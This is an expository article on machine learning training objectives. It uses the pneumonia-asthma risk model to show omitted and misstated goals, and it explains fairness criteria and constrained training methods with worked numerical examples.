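# Training objectives beyond predictive accuracy: fairness constraints, explanation constraints and omitted goals

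## What a learning objective says and what it leaves open

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. A lender, for instance, can use records of past loans to get a program that estimates whether a new applicant will repay. Somebody first has to decide what counts as a good program. The usual criterion is predictive accuracy, which is how often the program's predictions match what actually happened. Researchers have also written other aims into training, such as similar error rates for different groups of people (a fairness constraint) or reliance on the parts of the input that experts consider relevant (an explanation constraint). An aim that people care about but nobody writes into training is an omitted goal.

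### Learner, model and objective

Machine learning involves two programs. A person writes the first, which Enni and Assent (2021) call the machine learner in *Learning by Design*. The learner uses training data to search through possible rules and returns the second program, the model, which turns new inputs into predictions. People therefore design a model only indirectly, through the data and instructions they give the learner.

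The most important of those instructions is the objective, the quantity by which the learner compares candidate models. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes the standard case as a search through a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates for the one with the smallest loss on past observations. For $n$ training examples, with the loss averaged over them, that is

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{L}(h), \qquad \hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

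Here $x_i$ is an input (such as one patient's test results), $y_i$ is the recorded outcome, or label, and $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the simplest version, $\ell$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so $\hat{L}$ is the error rate. A model with 5 errors in 100 cases scores 0.05 and ranks above a model with 8 errors.

Nothing else about the two models affects the comparison. The formula gives each candidate a single number and ranks them by it, so a property that doesn't change the number can't change a model's rank. Enni and Assent conclude that if the objective leaves out an important goal, the learner might return a model that conflicts with it. The model may still meet the omitted goal, either because that goal happens to coincide with accuracy or by luck, since many models often fit the same data about equally well. Enni and Assent mention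 this risk in passing and don't test it, but a medical project from the 1990s shows what it can mean in practice.

### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, a group centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which is cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports their work with the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 findings and whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% of the patients had died. The group built models with eight methods on 9,847 of the cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

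Even the choice of how to count errors changed which model did best. In 1995, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues used the same patients and a learner that produces if-then rules, and varied the penalty for labelling someone who died as "low risk". When that penalty equalled the one for the opposite mistake, the rules were right for 89.9% of the test patients but put 422 of the 451 who died in the low-risk group. Calling everybody low risk would have been right for 89.6%. When the penalty was thirty times that for the opposite mistake, the rules put only 15 of the 451 in the low-risk group, but accuracy fell to 44.6% because they called so many survivors high risk. The clinicians on the project wanted about 99% of "low risk" patients to survive. Only the second set of rules met that standard; under the first, 90.2% survived.

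The rule learner next revealed a problem that no choice of error costs could have fixed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017), who trained the project's neural network, recalls that the rule learner produced an unexpected rule: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the team showed them the rule, they said after some thought that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. When they arrive with pneumonia, hospitals treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of practice, and later retellings tend to omit the "probably".

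The plan was to send low-risk patients home. A model with this rule could have led to asthmatic patients being sent home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that the team's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a weight. (AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) On the 14,199 patients, the networks' lead was only about 0.02. The team still refused to use them on real patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but it could not read a network to find other problems of the same kind. For example, pregnant women might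 also have received aggressive treatment and also looked safe. The logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the weight and change it from negative to zero or positive.

The worry about other hidden patterns was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the same records. It adds up separate terms for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and a doctor can inspect each term as a graph. It matched or beat the other methods they tried (AUC 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression). In this model, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

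None of this was a malfunction. In the records asthma really did go with survival, so a model that gave asthmatic patients a raised risk would have fitted the training data worse and ranked lower. By the standard of the objective, correcting the weight by hand damages the model. The trouble lies in the difference between two quantities:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, usual care}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, if sent home})$$

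The objective measured errors in estimating the probability of death in hospital, while the decision depended on the probability of death at home. Cooper and colleagues knew this and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They had no records of patients treated at home, and a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have been unethical. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the hospital probability risk "under current care" and concludes that the assumption was false, with the asthmatic patients as the counterexample. The evidence is indirect because nobody tested the assumption by sending those patients home, but the doctors' explanation for the low death rate makes the conclusion hard to doubt.

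Whether the model was wrong depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast costs and has no say in treatment would do better to leave the asthma effect in.

A prediction model can harm patients and still look accurate once it is in use. The asthma model would probably have lost accuracy, because patients labelled "low risk" would have started to die. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which accuracy does not drop. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and decides to keep it only for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because their predicted survival is short, even though such tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients then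 die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays high or even rises.

### Writing a further goal into the objective

There are two standard ways to add an aim to the loss. A penalty adds a term $R(h)$ that measures the unwanted behaviour, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \hat{L}(h) + \lambda R(h)$$

A constraint sets a limit $c$ that any acceptable model must respect:

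$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \hat{L}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(h) \le c$$

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 and a gap between two groups of 0.20, and a second model has a loss of 0.12 and a gap of 0.05. Minimizing the loss plus $\lambda$ times the gap selects the first model when $\lambda = 0.1$ (0.120 against 0.125) and the second when $\lambda = 0.2$ (0.14 against 0.13). A constraint that caps the gap at 0.10 rules out the first model however accurate it is.

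As Fazelpour notes, a constraint shrinks the set of candidate models, so the best remaining model can never have a lower training loss than the best model overall. It may have the same loss, so a constraint does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Whether it does can only be determined from the data.

### Fairness criteria

Most fairness criteria compare counts of correct and incorrect predictions across groups. For a yes/no prediction, a true positive is a correct "yes", a false positive is a mistaken "yes", a true negative is a correct "no", and a false negative is a mistaken "no". "Positive" is only a name for one of the two answers, which may be good or bad news. In the study by Ambrosino and colleagues, it meant "low risk", so a false positive was a patient who was labeled low risk but died.

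Take an invented lender whose model says "yes" to applicants it expects to repay, with 100 applicants in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model says yes (true positive, TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, model says no (false negative, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Would not repay, model says yes (false positive, FP) | 10 | 16 |
| Would not repay, model says no (true negative, TN) | 40 | 64 |

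The model is right for 80 people in each group, so a comparison of accuracy shows no difference at all.

Demographic parity requires the same share of "yes" predictions in each group, $(TP+FP)/(TP+FP+FN+TN)$. That share is 50% in group A and 32% in group B, so the model fails. Equal false positive rates require that people who would not repay have the same chance of a mistaken "yes" in each group, $FP/(FP+TN)$. The rate is 10/50 in A and 16/80 in B, both 20%, so the model passes. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, $TP/(TP+FN)$. The true positive rates are 40/50 in A and 16/20 in B, both 80%, so the model passes again. Equal precision requires that, among people who got a "yes", the same share would in fact repay in each group, $TP/(TP+FP)$. That share is 80% in A and 50% in B, so the model fails.

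So the same predictions are fair by two of these formulas and unfair by the other two. Correcting one failure can also create another problem. To reach demographic parity without changing its decisions for group A, the lender would have to approve 18 more people in group B. Only 4 of those it refused would repay, so at least 14 of the new approvals would be mistakes, raising the group's false positive rate from 20% to at least 37.5%. Fazelpour treats many fairness measures as one family of limits on how predictions, outcomes and group membership may be related, and notes that people still disagree about which of them should be called fairness. The learner uses whichever formula someone chooses.

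### Attributions, attention and rationales

An explanation constraint needs some measure of what a prediction depends on. An attribution, the general term for such a measure, gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part affected the prediction. In a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the word "dull" might get a score of −0.9 because it pushed the prediction strongly towards "unfavourable".

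One common attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. If a patient's predicted risk of death rises by 0.002 per extra year of age, the age entry of the gradient for that patient is 0.002. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) train models with a penalty on the gradient for inputs that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. They chose a penalty over a ban because annotators can be wrong. They also concede that gradients are an imperfect guide, since an input that matters can have a tiny gradient when the example is far from the boundary between two answers.

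Attention weights are numbers inside certain neural networks that set how much each part of an input contributes to a weighted sum of the parts. For "the film was dull", a network might give "dull" a weight of 0.7 and each of the other words 0.1. A rationale is a person's marking of the parts of an input that should, or should not, decide the answer, as when an annotator underlines "dull" in the review.

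Rationales would have helped only a little with the asthma rule. An annotator who marked asthma as irrelevant would have pushed its effect towards zero, but the doctors thought that asthma raises the danger. Other inputs in the records, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, may also carry part of the same information. Caruana advises against simply deleting such variables and prefers to keep them in a model that people can read and edit.

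### Absent, badly stated, or not achieved

A goal can fail in training for three different reasons, and the pneumonia project contains an example of each.

The objective may omit the goal. The project's early models predicted only death. Ambrosino and colleagues admitted assuming that low-risk patients would also do well in other ways, such as recovering from their symptoms and returning to normal activity. A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), added some of the missing outcomes to the target. It counted severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care along with death, and used records that included patients treated outside hospital. A missing goal can be added this way only when somebody can express it as a number. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example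 of hiring software, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although a learner typically can't optimise ethics and legality directly.

A goal may also be present but badly stated. The pneumonia objective used death in hospital as a stand-in for safety at home, which made asthmatic patients look safer than they were. A better objective can be hard to find. Adding treatment as an input and asking the model for a prediction without it can mislead, as van Geloven and colleagues show with a New Zealand model of heart disease. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%, which drops to 8% if the entry is changed to "no medication". This doesn't mean she should stop taking the medication, because the difference most likely arises from doctors prescribing it to people who were already at higher risk.

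Finally, even when the formula is sound, the learner may not find a model that scores well on it. The rule-based system in the 1997 study started from 738 candidate rules. It ranked them by strength and compared the empty set, the first rule alone, the first two, and so on. For any given setting of the error costs, it therefore considered at most 739 of the $2^{738}$ possible sets, and it may well have missed a better one. Modern methods search differently, but Enni and Assent note that these also often come with no guarantee of reaching the best model. Developers sometimes respond by choosing an objective that is easier to optimise but represents the task less faithfully. A penalty can fall short even when the search is perfect, because if $\lambda$ is too small, the top-ranked model will still do what the penalty was meant to discourage.

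A fix for one of these problems may not help with another. A better search would have helped with the 738 rules, but not with the asthmatic patients. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped with those patients either, because they would only have given a more precise estimate of how well the patients did under intensive care.

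## Training a model under a fairness constraint

A fairness criterion describes a whole population, but a learner has only a sample. Training therefore starts with an estimate of the gap between groups in the training data. For demographic parity with two groups, A and B, the estimate is

$$\hat g(h) = \left|\, \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} h(x_i) \,\right|$$

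where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people in each group. The invented lender said "yes" to 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, so its estimated gap is 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

### Replacing the count

It is hard to train a neural network to reduce this gap. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's internal numbers (its parameters) in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. But the gap depends on the number of approvals, which a small step rarely changes. Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and approves those with 0.5 or more. Raising a score from 0.40 to 0.45 doesn't change the number of approvals, while raising another from 0.49 to 0.50 adds one. The slope of the count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient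 descent can't use it to determine which way to change the parameters.

The usual remedy is to replace the count during training with a smooth quantity called a surrogate. One surrogate compares the groups' average scores instead of their shares of approvals. Another compares their average losses, as in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025).

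A surrogate gap can be zero while the real gap is large. Suppose four applicants in group A all score 0.6, and four in group B score 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 and 0.05. Both groups average 0.6, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the model approves everyone in group A and only half of group B. Anyone who trains with a surrogate therefore has to measure the real gap afterwards.

### What a penalty weight selects

The simplest way to use the surrogate is to add it to the loss with a fixed weight. Enni and Assent's "balancing terms", an early example from 2018, penalise differences in error rates between groups.

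To see how the weight works, suppose a learner has three models to choose from. The penalised objective is the error plus $\lambda$ times the gap, both in percentage points, and the lowest total wins:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Error 10%, gap 20 | Error 12%, gap 8 | Error 15%, gap 1 | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 10% error |
| 0.3 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 12% error |
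| 0.6 | 22.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15% error |

The 12% model overtakes the 10% model at $\lambda = 1/6$, where $10 + 20\lambda = 12 + 8\lambda$. The 15% model overtakes the 12% model at $\lambda = 3/7$. Any weight between about 0.17 and 0.43 therefore selects the 12% model.

If the middle model's error rises from 12% to 13.5% and its gap stays at 8 points, it beats the 10% model only when the weight $\lambda$ is above 0.29, and the 15% model only when $\lambda$ is below 0.21. No weight therefore selects the middle model, and as $\lambda$ grows, the learner switches directly from the 10% model to the 15% model at about 0.26. The constraint "gap at most 10 points" does select the middle model, because it rules out the 10% model and the middle model has the lower error of the two that remain.

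The jump occurs because a weighted sum can never select a middle model that lies above the straight line between the 10% model and the 15% model on a graph of error against gap. At a gap of 8 points, that line is at 13.2% error, so a weighted sum can select the model with 12% error but not one with more than 13.2%.

The problem arises because the penalty applies to every point of the gap, including those the limit allows. Penalising only the excess over 10 points would solve it. The 10% model would then be penalised for 10 points and the other two models for none, so any weight above 0.35 would select the 13.5% model.

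### Letting the weight change during training

Lagrangian training begins with the limit $c$ and adjusts the weight as it goes. It uses the expression

$$\mathcal{L}(h, \lambda) = \hat L(h) + \lambda\,\big(g(h) - c\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $g$ is the smooth version of the gap. The learner lowers this quantity by changing the model and raises it by changing $\lambda$, in alternating steps:

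$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(g(h) - c)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta'\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(h_\theta, \lambda)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are step sizes. If the limit is 0.10, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the current gap is 0.20, the weight rises by 0.05, and the next change to the model does more to close the gap. If the gap later falls to 0.06, the weight drops by 0.02 and the loss counts for relatively more.

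Setting $\eta$ to zero gives an ordinary fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They prove that the problem with the three models also occurs in a smooth setting, where the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit such as 0.5. The solution is $x \approx 0.52$, but minimising $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ never finds it. Any weight $\lambda$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the limit by an unnecessarily wide margin and has the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

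Their other objections apply even when a suitable weight exists. Developers can't tell from a weight of 0.3 how large a gap to expect, so they search by trial and error, and every trial is a full training run. In one example, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a systematic search took seven runs. Fixed weights also make it easier to relax a requirement unnoticed, because lowering $\lambda$ looks like routine tuning, whereas an outsider can see and dispute an increase in a stated limit from 5 points to 8.

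Ramirez and colleagues tested the tuning problem on a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, both as fixed weights and as step sizes for $\lambda$. None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When used as step sizes, 15 of the 20 values hit the target. Accuracy was 84% with the Lagrangian method and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a good fixed weight, so the experiment shows only that weights are hard to tune. The Lagrangian method added about 5% to the computing time per run on this task and under 2% on the task with the zero parameters.

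Constraints also have drawbacks. Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't by itself solve the problem with the 13.5% model, because each update to the model still minimises a weighted sum. When $\lambda$ rises to about 0.26, training switches to the 15% model, the gap falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and training switches back. Plain alternating updates fail to settle on the cosine problem for the same reason, and Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which is another setting to tune. Training in small batches also makes each estimate of the gap noisy, so $\lambda$ may keep fluctuating. Where the aim is a preference with no meaningful threshold, Ramirez and colleagues consider a penalty the better choice.

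An augmented Lagrangian, one form of damping, adds a term based on the squared excess over the limit, much like the penalty that fixed the 13.5% model. In *AL-COLE*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) compared it with the ordinary Lagrangian on COMPAS, a set of American court records often used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Their constraint limited how much a prediction could change when only the recorded gender or race changed. With the augmented version, the weights changed more smoothly, and the share of predictions that changed with gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

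*Fairness Constraints*, by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), also includes a version that reverses the problem, minimising unfairness subject to a limit on lost accuracy. In the example, an error limit of 14% would select the model with 13.5% error. This version suits organisations that must justify a practice as a business necessity under anti-discrimination law.

### Reductions and reweighting

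Combining the alternating 10% and 15% models can provide a solution. Suppose a lender uses the 15% model for a random 53% of applicants and the 10% model for the rest. If both models favour the same group, the combined gap is 10 points and the combined error is 12.6%, which is lower than the 13.5% model's error. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different answers by chance.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds a general method on this idea. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses a weight for each constraint, giving more weight to constraints that the model violates more. In each round, choosing the model is an ordinary training problem with altered penalties on its predictions. The method stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by choosing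 differently, and it returns a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

For demographic parity with two groups, the altered costs are simple. A mistake normally costs 1 and a correct answer 0. The method adds $\delta_A$ to the cost of a "yes" in group A and $\delta_B$ in group B, with

$$p_A\,\delta_A + p_B\,\delta_B = 0$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the data. For the lender, whose groups are the same size, take $\delta_A = 0.2$ and $\delta_B = -0.2$. For somebody in group A who would repay, a "no" now costs 1 and a "yes" costs 0.2, a difference of 0.8. For somebody in group A who would not repay, a "yes" costs 1.2 and a "no" nothing. In group B the differences are 1.2 for people who would repay and 0.8 for people who would not. These differences become the weights of the training examples, so the next model takes more care over people in group A who would default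 and people in group B who would repay. Approvals fall in group A and rise in group B.

Any learner that accepts weighted examples can do this, including decision trees and neural networks. The final model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, although the training data must record it. Agarwal and colleagues leave training without group records as an open problem. Their method covers demographic parity and equalised odds but not equal precision, which is measured over the people who got a "yes". That set changes with every new model, and the method needs fixed sets. Users who don't want a random mixture of models can try a grid of values for $\delta$ and keep the best single model. This works for two groups, but with four groups the grid already has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

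Reweighting is a simpler relative. It chooses the weights once, before training, so that group membership and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. The weight for a person in group $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$w(a, y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

In the lender's data, 50 of 100 people in group A would repay and 20 of 100 in group B, or 70 of 200 overall. If group and repayment were unrelated, each group would contain 35 people who would repay. The people who would repay therefore get a weight of 35/50 = 0.7 in group A and 35/20 = 1.75 in group B. Those who would not repay get 1.3 in group A and about 0.81 in group B. The method is easy to use with existing software, and the city of Amsterdam applied it to a model for checking welfare applications. But it doesn't involve measuring the finished model's gap, so it can't guarantee that the gap will stay within a particular limit.

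Agarwal and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, including COMPAS and records of American law students. They trained on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Reweighting gave good trade-offs between error and gap but often left a substantial gap. Post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's predictions separately for each group, brought the gap close to zero but sometimes produced more errors than their own method. It also requires knowing every applicant's group at the time of the decision. Their method matched or beat the alternatives within statistical uncertainty.

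### Recent comparisons

For neural networks there is still no standard method. Kliachkin and colleagues compared four ways of training under a constraint on census data from Oklahoma. The task was to predict from nine facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000. There were 17,917 people, divided into white and non-white, and the network didn't see which group a person belonged to. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between the groups. They ran each method ten times and then measured the fairness criteria on people held out from training. In the fairness columns, zero means equality:

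| Training method | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

Stochastic Ghost solves a small constrained problem at every step to choose the direction of that step. The switching method takes a step to reduce the loss if the model meets the constraint, and a step to reduce the violation if it doesn't. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian gave perhaps the best compromise, with about 30% less inequality by the equalised-odds measure and an error rate 1.4 points higher. Error rates varied by one or two points between runs of the same method, so the smaller differences in error rate mean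 little.

The switching method kept the difference in loss closest to zero, yet its fairness figures were slightly worse than those of ordinary training. Kliachkin and colleagues attribute this to settings that favoured the loss over the constraint, but that is hard to reconcile with how well the method met the constraint. A more likely cause is the use of the difference in loss as a surrogate for fairness. Comparing average losses is close to comparing accuracy, and groups can have equal accuracy but very unequal approval rates, as they did with the invented lender.

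In another test, with data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status, a penalty did about as well as three of the constrained methods on the training data. On new people, the model trained with the penalty broke the limit for the divorced group. Finding a good weight for the penalty also took considerable preliminary work. None of the methods has been proven to work on a problem like this, and Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm that has. Proofs are available for some simpler kinds of model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey exact solvers that can prove a solution is the best possible, but these are often too slow for large problems.

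Another approach builds the constraint into the network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final "fairness layer" that takes a batch of raw scores and returns the nearest batch that meets the limit. If a batch contains equal numbers from both groups, the average score is 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and the gap between the averages is limited to 0.01, the layer lowers every score in A and raises every score in B by 0.095. The new averages are 0.505 and 0.495. Because the layer is present during training, the rest of the network learns to produce scores that remain useful after the shift.

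Troxell and colleagues compared the layer with fixed penalties and with the same shift applied only after training. On two collections of face photographs, with five kinds of network, the layer had the highest accuracy every time. In one network trained to detect smiles, accuracy was 91.8% with the layer and 88.8% when the shift came after training. The penalised versions got about 50%, roughly what a model achieves by giving everyone the same answer. This was a harsh test of penalties because the limit was a difference of one thousandth in average scores, and a weight large enough to enforce it outweighed the rest of the objective. Penalties would probably have done better under a looser limit.

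A second experiment predicted hourly wages for 1,200 employees, with ten constraints on the average errors for groups such as men, women and people over 50. The layer met all ten. A penalty with a weight of 100 also met them all, but its squared error was 12% higher. A weight of 10 met nine, and a weight of 1 met only one. Shifting the predictions after the model had finished was almost as accurate as the layer, but it lowered the predicted wages of 319 people.

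The layer's guarantee applies only to average scores, so approval rates can still differ between groups after the lender applies a threshold. It also needs a batch of applications, because a lender who decides one at a time has no group averages to compare. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues keep a running weight that grows when recent batches exceed the limit, and they prove that the average gap approaches the limit over a long series. Both methods require the lender to know each applicant's group. Constraints based on true outcomes, such as equalised odds, also require those outcomes, which the lender doesn't have when an application arrives. On 32 artificial datasets, the layer ranked first in 22 to 27, depending on batch sizes, but it did worse than its rivals on six to eight where the scores also had to stay within a narrow range.

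### Whether the constraint holds for new people

A model that meets a limit on its training data may break it once in use. The most basic reason is sampling error. The invented lender approved 16 of the 20 people in group B who would repay, a true positive rate of 80%. With only 20 people, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

so the true rate could easily be 65% or 95%. The total size of the dataset doesn't help if one group is small. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of model, the amount by which the gap on new data can exceed the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the size of the group in question. For equalised odds, only the people in the group with a given outcome count. Four times as many of them would halve the uncertainty.

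Training makes the problem worse, because the learner searches for a model that looks fair on these particular people. A branch of theory called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct", asks how much data is enough despite such a search. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend it to constraints. Their definition requires that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable under the constraints and every average requirement is within $\epsilon$ of its limit. They prove that the number of examples needed is of the order of

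$$N \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures how varied the candidate models are and $C$ is a constant. Ordinary learning needs the same order of data, so constraints don't make learning harder in this sense. But the learner needs that many examples from each population that a constraint mentions, which for a fairness constraint includes the smallest group.

Chamon and Ribeiro also explain why a penalty has no comparable guarantee. Ordinary theory guarantees only that the total of the error and the weighted gap will be similar on new data. In the earlier example, the model with an error of 12% and a gap of 8 points had a total of 14.4 at a weight of 0.3. Its total would also be 14.4 if its error on new data were 9% and its gap were 18 points.

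For neural networks they prove a weaker result, in which the requirement still holds approximately but with an additional loss of accuracy that more data doesn't remove. Boero and colleagues show that an augmented Lagrangian removes this loss under further assumptions. Both results describe solutions of the training problem, and with a neural network nobody can be sure that training has found one.

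Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, avoid this difficulty by testing the model that training actually produced. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, introduced them. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, which should be zero or less, and a tolerated probability of failure, $\delta$. The algorithm $a$, which turns data $D$ into a model, must satisfy

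$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test. It then runs the test on the other part, calculating a cautious upper bound on the undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

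Suppose a false positive rate must not exceed 10%, and a candidate has a rate of 7% among 1,000 held-out people who would not repay. With $\delta = 0.05$, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.039$$

The upper bound is 10.9%, so the candidate fails. With 5,000 people and the same rate, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points and the candidate passes. The guarantee covers only one test on the held-out data. It no longer holds if a developer keeps revising the model until a version passes on the same people.

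Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Three standard methods predicted the students' grades from entrance exams, and on average all three overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between those average errors within 0.05 grade points with about 95% probability. In a related test, algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five fairness criteria and over 250 trials. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn, the software for the reductions method, and the constraint method of Zafar and colleagues each violated at least one. The comparison isn't quite even, since those two methods always return a model. The Seldonian algorithms may refuse to return one, as they did when data was scarce, though this ability is a large part of their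 purpose. Some of the faster Seldonian versions rely on statistical approximations, so their guarantee is also approximate.

More data doesn't correct errors in the group records. Suppose two groups are the same size and a random 20% of people in each are recorded in the wrong group. Each recorded group is then 80% one group and 20% the other, and the measured gap is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times the real one. If the constraint limits the measured gap to 10 points, a model at that limit has a true gap of almost 17 points. If the mistakes are more common among people with certain scores, the measured gap may be too large or too small, and you can't tell which from the records alone.

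The guarantees also depend on new people coming from the same populations as the training data. For example, a model might approve 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. If 35% of each group would repay, both have an approval rate of 41% and the model meets demographic parity exactly. If a local recession lowers the share in group B to 20%, that group's approval rate drops to 32%, 9 percentage points below group A's, although the model hasn't changed. The model would still meet equalised odds after this change, but not if it became worse at recognising who in group B would repay. A safety test on old records can't detect either change, so a lender would have to keep measuring the gap.

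### What a constraint costs in accuracy

Part of the loss of accuracy comes from the fairness criterion itself. In the lender's data, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, so even a perfect model would violate demographic parity, with approval rates 30 points apart. Closing that gap requires at least 30 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, an error rate of 15%. The perfect model would satisfy equalised odds without any loss of accuracy, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups.

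Measured losses of accuracy under fairness constraints vary widely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports the losses on five datasets when a constraint adjusts the decisions of a trained model. The loss was at most 3.5 percentage points on COMPAS and on census data, and one model on COMPAS became slightly more accurate. On MEPS, the loss was between 7.1 and 13.3 points. On another dataset, three kinds of model all cut the gap in approvals by 96 to 97%, but their accuracy fell by 15.9, 14.8 and 1.0 points. On student records, one model lost 7.6 points while its gap grew. Some of these losses come from a change in the decision objective that accompanied the constraint, so they probably overstate the loss caused by the fairness constraint itself.

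Constraints during training reduced accuracy less in the Oklahoma test, by 0.3 to 3.5 points across the four constrained methods, but they also closed much less of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most methods could reduce gaps substantially with little effect on accuracy, though the Dutch census was the main exception. Fairness can often be improved with little loss of accuracy because, as Vidal and Ferry point out, a developer can choose the fairest of several models that are about equally accurate.

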